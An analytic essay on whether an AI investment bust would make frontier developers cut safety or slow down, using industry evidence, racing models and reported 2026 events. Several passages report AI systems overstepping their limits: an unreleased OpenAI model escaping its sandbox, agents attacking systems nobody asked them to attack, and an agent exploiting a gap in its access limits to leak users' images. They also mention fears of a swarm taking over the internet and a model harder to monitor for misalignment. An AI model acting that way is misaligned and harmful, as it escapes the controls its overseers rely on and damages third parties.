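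Airlines and reactors also have inspectors who limit how far safety can fall. Rose points out that market incentives alone decide an airline's safety spending only where the airline would choose to do more than the FAA requires. An airline that would choose to do less must still meet the legal minimum, even when it is short of money. AI developers make more of these decisions themselves, so they have more room to cut. If close inspection kept the largest airlines safe in lean years, frontier developers could behave more like the small airlines, despite their size. If the large airlines stayed safe because they could get money more easily, Google and Meta would have the same protection, but companies that depend on new investment would not.

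AI developers also differ from airlines in whom their failures would harm. A crash kills an airline's own customers and frightens others away, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. The firms Cohn and Wardlaw studied cut safety even though injuries were expensive for them, and a developer has less reason to hold back when the harm falls on others.

Nuclear operators do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe either. US law limits their liability through the Price-Anderson Act, and Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the cover it required at about $660 million, far less than the damage a major release of radiation could cause. The incentive Hausman describes comes mainly from lost electricity sales, so it encourages operators to prevent problems that would stop a reactor for weeks, which are the kind recorded in the data.

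All of this research must rely on events common enough to count. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown and had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller failures. That assumption is shakier for workplace injuries, which are mostly sprains, bruises, cuts and the like. One measure that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts at an Alcoa factory, would do nothing to prevent an explosion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. An AI developer can count how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but may learn little from that about whether a much more capable system would escape control.

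The oil companies' restraint is less reassuring for AI than it looks. Lenders could see a company's exploration spending in its accounts and would lose money if a gamble failed, so they had the means and a reason to discourage risky exploration. They would have the same reason to object if a developer borrowed heavily to build one enormous data centre. But skipping a month of safety tests would appear in the accounts as a saving, and it would bring in revenue sooner. On an oil field, routine cuts are separate from large gambles, but a developer that releases a powerful model without proper testing is making a routine cut and taking a large gamble at once. Lenders who want lower costs might even encourage it.

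Keeley's banks may be the better comparison for gambles like that. They took risks whose losses would fall largely on the deposit insurer, and their insured depositors had no reason to watch them. The public has good reason to watch AI developers but usually cannot see which tests they have skipped.

Most of this evidence also compares companies that were short of money with others that were not. Rose's method removes anything that affected every airline in the same year. An investment bust, however, would make most developers poorer at the same time. Accident rates for the US airline industry as a whole do not seem to have followed its overall profits between 1955 and 1986, but a few decades of yearly figures may be too few to reveal a modest effect. Another possible explanation is that companies take fewer risks when their competitors are also struggling. These industries cannot show whether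 AI developers would do the same, because an airline that falls a few months behind its rivals does not expect one of them to dominate aviation permanently.

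## Whether a bust would make an agreement to slow down easier

A developer that slows down alone can lose its customers and still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. If all frontier developers slowed down together, none would fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Amodei backed a joint pause in January 2026, he added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A bust might make such an agreement easier by leaving fewer companies at the frontier, each with less to gain from carrying on.

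### When two firms would stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve the same technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good, and the danger remains until both have stopped. A firm that stops alone keeps the product it has already built, but it loses customers as its rival continues to improve.

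Suppose the firms are level and one of them expects the other to stay where it is. Going on a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage, but also exposes them to the chance of a disaster. It prefers to stop when

proportional gain in profit from further progress ≤ rate of disaster.

If another year of progress adds 20 percent to a firm's profit, the firm continues while the annual rate of disaster is below 20 percent and wants to stop once it is higher. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

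The stopping point depends only on the percentage, so a bust that halved profits at every level of technology would not move it. Similarly, a general fall in value changes nothing in Gan's model.

A bust does move the stopping point if progress then adds a smaller percentage. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the market grows as the technology improves, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. Suppose half of the 20 percent gain comes from market growth and half from taking the rival's customers. If a bust halves the gain from market growth, the firms stop when the rate of disaster reaches 15 percent a year. A firm far ahead of its rival has few customers left to take, so it would stop at close to 10 percent even without a bust.

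Debt has the opposite effect. The firms in the model have none, but the condition is easy to extend to firms that do. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year and pays 2 in interest. Progress that raises its earnings by 20 percent adds 2 to the 8 left for its owners, a gain of 25 percent. If a bust halves its earnings but not its interest, the same progress adds 1 to the remaining 3, a gain of 33 percent. The owners would then accept a higher rate of disaster before wanting to stop.

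### When nobody can see a rival stop

Developers train AI systems in private, so one could stop for months before its rivals were sure of it. In a second version of the model, each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. The delay hurts the first firm to stop, because its rival keeps taking its customers and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, each firm prefers to keep racing as long as the other does, although both would rather stop together. They may then race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

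Fudenberg and Koh work out how long is too long for a race in which the gains and the danger stay constant. Let α be the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, β the proportional loss from its rival's progress, λ the rate of disaster and r the discount rate. Endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

The formula applies once λ is above α, when both firms would already prefer a joint stop. With invented values of 20 percent a year for α, 10 percent for β, 25 percent for λ and 15 percent for r, the limit is five years. If news of a stop takes less than five years on average to arrive, the firms always stop eventually, though each would like the other to go first. A higher rate of disaster lengthens the limit, so firms in this model find it easier to stop when the technology is more dangerous.

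### A rival that may never stop

In the third version, each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a rational company might behave the same way if stopping would bankrupt it. Trust means the probability that the rival is willing to stop. With the numbers above and an average delay of one year, neither firm ever stops if trust is below 43 percent. If trust is 65 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 16 percent.

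Quicker detection helps one kind of agreement to stop and weakens another. In the first, one firm stops and waits for the other to follow, which is less risky when it can quickly tell whether the other has. In the second, both firms stop on an agreed date. Quicker detection weakens this kind because a firm loses little by continuing past the date until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

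In the example, suppose trust is 65 percent and the average delay is four years. The firms can then stop on an agreed date, though they may also race forever. If better monitoring cuts the delay to three years and four months, waiting to check becomes too tempting while going first is still too risky, so neither firm ever stops. If the delay falls to one year, going first becomes worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that a large improvement would restore.

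### What a bust would change

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to three kinds of bust, starting from the same invented numbers.

| What the bust does | Average delay above which endless racing can persist | Trust needed when news takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | 5.0 years | 43% |
| Cuts the gain from progress from 20 to 15 percent | 8.9 years | 28% |
| Doubles the discount rate from 15 to 30 percent | 2.5 years | 63% |
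| Does both | 4.4 years | 42% |

When firms gain less from progress, they can tolerate slower monitoring and a less trustworthy rival. Impatience has the opposite effect, because the reward for stopping is a long stream of safe profits, and an impatient firm puts little value on the later ones. A bust that both reduced the gains from progress and made firms more impatient would leave an agreement about as difficult as before.

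A bust could also reduce developers' trust in each other. A developer may believe that a profitable rival will keep its word but doubt one that needs a better model to repay its debts. If the trust needed for an agreement fell from 43 to 28 percent while actual trust fell from 60 to 20 percent, an agreement that was possible before the bust would become impossible.

The best reason to expect a bust to help is that a joint halt would save developers the enormous sums they spend on developing the technology, just when money was hardest to raise. The model leaves this out because its firms pay nothing for development. During a halt, real developers could live on sales of the AI systems they already had. They would save less if they had to pay for computing power regardless, as Anthropic must under most of its contracts. And a company that loses money even on its existing customers could not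 survive by stopping development.

A bust might also make a halt easier to see, because outsiders notice when a company cancels a data centre, dismisses its researchers or sells its chips. Selling chips also makes the halt harder to reverse, and so more believable. But a company can stop building data centres and keep training models on the chips it has, so its rivals could mistake a budget cut for a halt. A company that did halt could also restart cheaply if the bust left plenty of second-hand chips and unemployed researchers.

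*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for restarting, and finds that restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater and firms are more patient. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms keep new capabilities to themselves for longer before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A developer desperate for revenue might make restraint easier by releasing its models sooner, but it would also be less patient, so the overall effect could go either way.

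### The call of September 2026

The most prominent attempt at an agreement came before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

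Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps did not have to happen strictly in that order. Companies would keep training models throughout, but take enough time to make them safe and let the evaluators confirm it. Amodei thought even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

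Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and it addresses the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe. Evaluators inside each company could tell its rivals within days whether it had slowed down. If they were in place before a bust, they might also make up for some of the trust it destroyed, provided companies short of money did not remove them.

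The other leaders replied quickly. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hassabis soon gave his support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing.

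The leading developers could agree, at least in words, while money was plentiful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. When a leader asks everyone to slow down, others may suspect that it wants to protect its lead. A struggling company that made the same request during a bust would be just as suspect, because a slowdown would give it time to catch up or raise money.

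### The antitrust problem

Amodei's second step could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint limit on development might count as one. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for it.

Both remarks soon became evidence in court, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes xAI's models), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The suit may fail, because companies can support the same idea in public without making an agreement. But it could still discourage the communication that a joint slowdown needs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm stops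 only because it expects the other to stop, and companies that tell each other they will stop may be creating evidence against themselves.

Some critics oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, treat the request for one as a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without it. A bust would probably make the legal problem worse, because a pact between the two or three remaining developers would cover nearly the whole market, and companies losing money would have an obvious commercial motive to limit competition. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless.

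### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed building more data centres.

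The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to Gan's summary of its text. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow human intentions. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines it, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

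The signatories say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it is only morally binding. The accord defers the question of turning the four layers into law. It does not require companies to publish the audit results, so a rival might learn little from them. It also sets no limit on the speed of development, though such a limit was the main purpose of Amodei's second step. No Chinese developer signed it.

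In Gan's model, an accord like this does not slow the race, because each developer still chooses how much computing power to devote to capability research and still gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could lower the risk, but developers in the model respond to added safety by going faster. If audits made safety research more productive, for example, the faster race would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

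### One developer's restraint

If an agreement failed, one developer could still slow down alone. Gan calculates the effect in the main example, where three developers each spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research and the disaster risk is 75 percent.

| Research share after slowing down | Rivals' research share if one developer slows | Disaster risk if one developer slows | Disaster risk if all three slow |
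|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one developer's restraint reduces the risk by less than a third as much as the same restraint adopted as a common rule. If all three developers accept a delay of no more than 12 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei had in mind, the risk falls to 47 percent. That is a larger reduction than one developer can achieve by giving up almost all its capability research.

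In the model, a voluntary promise by all three to follow the strict rule would not last, because each could gain by secretly speeding up again. This is another reason detection matters so much.

A bust would also change how rivals respond to restraint. When one developer slows down slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a disaster, which encourages caution. But a little extra speed may also improve the rival's chances by more than before, which encourages racing. Gan finds that when N developers are nearly level, the incentive for caution is stronger if the prize divided by the continuing stake is more than N(N − 2). For three developers the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio in the main example.

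If a bust halved the prize and left the stake unchanged, the ratio would fall to 1.5. The race would be slower overall, but rivals would respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up slightly. If the bust removed one of the three developers, the dividing line would fall to zero, and the remaining rival would respond to restraint by slowing down, whatever the size of the prize. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread after a bust that removes a rival than after one that only shrinks the prize.

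### Whether poorer developers would agree more readily

Having fewer companies also makes it easier to trust that everyone will comply. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that every rival complies is then 41 percent for a developer with four rivals and 80 percent for a developer with one. But if the bust left that one rival so desperate that its chance of complying fell to 40 percent, the advantage would be gone.

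The events of September suggest that the number of developers was not the main obstacle to an agreement. The heads of six companies signed a common text within 17 days of Amodei's essay. But antitrust law, the behaviour of Chinese developers and the wishes of an administration that wanted them to press ahead were beyond the companies' control, and a bust would not remove any of these obstacles. If Chinese developers seemed to be catching up because American ones had run short of money, Washington might be even less willing to accept a slowdown.

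Anton Leicht argues that a crash would discredit warnings about AI and weaken public support for regulating it. Many of the people who warn about powerful AI also predict that it will arrive soon, and many voters would see a crash as proof that these people had believed the industry's hype. Politicians would then have little reason to restrain a technology that seemed to have failed.

A fall in profits is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, though. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were the speed of progress and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and neither depended on whether investors would get their money back. If the crash happened because AI stopped improving, support for rules would fall, but so would the immediate need for them. It would be more worrying if investors left while the models kept improving. People would then stop listening to warnings that were still correct,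 perhaps until another serious incident.

The posts that Remmelt gathered predict the opposite, that weakened companies would put up less resistance to restrictions. Both predictions could come true for different kinds of rules. A crash might help people who want to block data centres or protect jobs, because others can support those goals without believing that AI will become extremely powerful. Support for a common rule on the pace of frontier research does depend on that belief, so Leicht's argument is stronger for the kind of agreement that would ease the race.

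Governments would have reasons to avoid a slowdown after a crash. Trump paired the accord with support for data centres even when investment was high, and a government facing job losses would be under more pressure to get companies building again. Critics already warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established AI companies, and a limit on development that came with public money would seem to prove them right. Yet a rescue would give the government power over developers that it lacks while they can raise money elsewhere. It could lend to a failing company on condition that outside evaluators stayed on site and the company kept to a common limit on the pace of development. Developers that needed no rescue, such as Google, could refuse those terms unless the government made them law.

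## What AI developers did in the boom and in the autumn 2026 sell-off

Frontier developers had more money in 2025 and early 2026 than ever before, yet several rushed their safety work in those months. This suggests that a shortage of money is not the main cause of corner-cutting. The clearest moves towards caution began in August 2026, a few weeks before AI shares started to fall.

### Corner-cutting when money was plentiful

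On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. Eleven days later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testers' time with new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and still checked thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation may explain part of the cut, but one person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

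In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Even with these conditions, the policy allows OpenAI's precautions to depend on those of its rivals, as Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model.

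Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and took three weeks to publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Google called the first release experimental, though the public could already use it. xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4, launched in July 2025. A late card doesn't prove that a developer skipped any tests, but outsiders could not check while people were already using the model. A shortage of money is very unlikely to explain Google's delay, since its parent company had made a profit of $100 billion the year before. xAI's case is less clear because it had just raised $10 billion, but half of that was debt and it was spending very quickly.

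Anthropic raised $30 billion on 12 February 2026 and loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy 12 days later. Earlier versions had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such promises alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Weakening a commitment does less harm than skipping a safety test, unless the company later does something the earlier commitment would have ruled out.

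OpenAI and Anthropic both cited rivals when they explained their policy changes, and both had just secured enormous sums. So developers can cut corners even when they aren't short of money. Money may still make a difference, but nobody can observe how a poorer OpenAI would have tested o3. A boom also increases the potential reward along with developers' budgets, and the larger reward may have mattered more, as higher demand did in the metal mines that Charles and colleagues studied.

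### How far AI shares fell

Optimism about AI had been the main driver of rising share prices for a year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and other AI leaders quickly backed him. On Monday morning, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6 percent and Nvidia more than 3 percent. But Alphabet, Google's parent, was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent.

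Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI stopped improving so fast, the companies that buy chips could stop adding data centres and keep using the ones they had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, but chip sellers would lose sales.

The wider market soon recovered, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October. A larger fall came on 5 November, when the index dropped 5.5 percent, its worst day in 19 months, and closed nearly 12 percent below the record. Nvidia lost 9 percent and its competitor AMD 17 percent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) links the fall to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made investors fear closer scrutiny of AI, and to delays and funding worries in the building of data centres. Voters had also backed limits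 on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The day before the fall had been the American market's best in three months, according to AP's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

Chip shares fell the most, with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). AI shares fell again on 4 December, and the Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was only half a percent below its close on 5 November.

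The sell-off was not an investment bust, because money for AI was still available. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, raised $5 billion the same September weekend that Amodei's essay came out. Anthropic raised $81 billion two weeks after the worst day in November. OpenAI came closest to a shortage because investors gave it less than it asked for, but it still had enough cash to last for years. Chip shares fell further in 2022 without a bust. The sell-off could still become a bust if it lasts long enough for lenders and investors to withdraw.

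### Two pauses and two releases at OpenAI

The table sets the main market events beside what developers did.

| Date in 2026 | Money and share prices | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Technology shares had regained most of July's losses | OpenAI pauses some frontier training |
| By 11 September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12–14 September | Chipmakers fall; Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rise | Anthropic offers outside evaluators permanent access |
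| Late September | | OpenAI pauses training again |
| 6 October | Nasdaq closes at a record | |
| Late October | OpenAI lowers its fundraising target | |
| 5 November | Nasdaq falls 5.5 percent | |
| 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
| 29–30 November | Chip index down a quarter in two months | Google describes faster releases; Anthropic announces a delay in training |
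| 4 December | Nasdaq ends at 24,187 | |

Both of OpenAI's pauses came before the Nasdaq peaked. In August, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests a system. In response, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company said it wanted to make sure the technology was safe (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*). It then improved its security, but agents escaped again in September and it stopped training a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the report to 26 September.

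OpenAI later said that the September pause, which covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a TechCrunch article, describes one of the incidents behind the pause. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the limits on its internet access, reached public chatbot services and leaked users' images. Such an accident gives a company strong reasons to stop, whatever its shares or its rivals are doing.

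A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to pause training. In September, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips not training a model can serve customers, so a pause costs less when customers are waiting. The shortage could have affected the September pause, but it does not explain the August one, which came before Astra launched.

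Slower training did not make every release more cautious, since a developer can pause work on its next model while selling one that is harder to oversee. OpenAI had held Astra back to strengthen its safeguards, but *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that the model is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

GPT-6.2 is the release most likely to have been rushed because of financial pressure. It came out on 17 November, while OpenAI was struggling to complete its funding round, and Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy found that indebted oil companies finished projects early before negotiating with lenders. But OpenAI might have released an update two months after Astra anyway. To tell whether it rushed, we would need to know how long it tested GPT-6.2 and whether it moved the release date forward after investors pulled back.

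### A delay at Anthropic and faster releases at Google

Anthropic's main change during the September sell-off was to let outsiders watch it more closely. On 12 September it promised evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Amodei, the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. Anthropic thus kept this promise through the worst of the sell-off, though it was also raising a record amount of money at the time.

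Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a more direct test because it affects speed. The company announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. OpenAI had been reacting to an accident, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic's delay.

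Some commenters on that post doubted that the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The evaluators inside the company could help settle this if Anthropic lets them report what its chips were doing.

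Even a real pause in pretraining may delay dangerous capabilities only a little, because research continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the delay from each of Anthropic's measures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
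| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and the estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers observe those periods even as progress speeds up. Even so, Amodei could be right to call the six weeks substantial, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead over rivals while moving the date of dangerous AI by no more than a few days.

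Staffing also seems to have shifted towards safety. OpenAI moved resources to safety in August, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This is weak evidence about the industry, because companies announce such moves but tend not to announce cuts. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September over the danger of human extinction.

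Google was speeding up as Anthropic postponed its next model. On 29 November the Financial Times reported, as relayed by another 凤凰网 article, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, attributed recent gains in the Gemini models and their faster release partly to recursive self-improvement. The technology analyst Dan Ives had predicted on 14 September that other developers would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. But Kavukcuoglu's explanation was about what Google's own AI could do, and Google might have gone just as fast if its rivals had not paused.

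### When caution moves share prices

Developers called for caution a few days before chip shares fell in September, which suggests that the falling market did not make them careful. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals on 9 September, Amodei published his call for caution on the 12th, and chip shares fell on the 14th.

Those calls were probably not the only reason for the fall. On the same Monday, oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5 percent, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates again. Higher rates tend to hurt the shares of fast-growing companies, but they do not easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while chipmakers fell. One would expect that pattern if investors thought chip buyers might spend less.

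Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun, because the developers had not announced a training halt that covered all of them. OpenAI had paused some of its training four weeks earlier, so his objection is that one developer's pause does not slow the race. Investors sold chip shares anyway, which suggests they thought a wider slowdown was possible.

The order of events is less useful for identifying the cause in November. Anthropic's delay came after chip shares had fallen, so the fall could have influenced it. But investors may have sold chip shares in October because they expected developers to slow down, in which case the expected slowdown caused the fall. A lasting agreement to slow down could also cause an investment bust, by removing the demand that chipmakers and data-centre builders have borrowed to meet. The race would then ease before the money ran out, and a later observer might mistakenly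 conclude that the shortage of money had eased it.

A third possibility is that the same events frightened both developers and investors. The escape of OpenAI's agents gave the company a reason to pause and politicians a reason to restrict AI, and fear of restrictions helped to bring shares down on 5 November. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, also reports that a wave of hacks, some of them only suspected to involve AI, made the warnings seem more urgent. In that case, developers' caution and falling share prices would occur together even if neither affected the other.

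Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had postponed training its next AI model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. (The headline mentions a release, but the delay was to training.) Investors might have welcomed a cut in spending, expected a careful company to have less trouble with regulators, or bought for some unrelated reason, and one day's rise isn't enough to tell which. It is still a small piece of evidence that shareholders don't always punish a developer for slowing down.

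### Politics and the money each developer had

Developers also had political reasons to look careful. Altman told staff that focusing on safety would have downsides but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of its belief in the laws it was proposing. The new Congress was due to meet in January, and calls for restrictions were growing, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A developer that expects new rules can gain by showing that it already follows sensible ones, and this incentive would have existed even if shares had kept rising.

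Comparing developers in the same months removes some of these problems, because they all faced the same elections and stock market, but it shows no clear pattern. OpenAI had the most trouble raising money, but it paused before that trouble became public and released GPT-6.2 in the middle of it. Anthropic had just raised more than any of the others and slowed down, while Google, which could pay for its work out of advertising, sped up. Plentiful money therefore did not consistently make developers either careful or hasty.

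Three companies are too few to separate the effect of money from the effects of their other differences. OpenAI had suffered the escapes, and Anthropic was near the front of the race, where its revised policy still allowed for a delay. Google may have gained more than the others from using AI in its research. The autumn sell-off also did very little to threaten any developer's survival, and developers with enough cash for several years do not have to choose between running safety tests and paying their staff.

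Most of what the developers changed was also visible from outside, such as a release date or a paused training run. A developer short of money would more likely cut back where outsiders rarely see it, for example by giving testers fewer days, allotting less computing power to safety research, or leaving more faults to fix after release. Evaluators inside the companies could record these choices for each model now, while money is still available. If a bust came later, they could compare each developer with its own earlier record, as Rose did with airlines.
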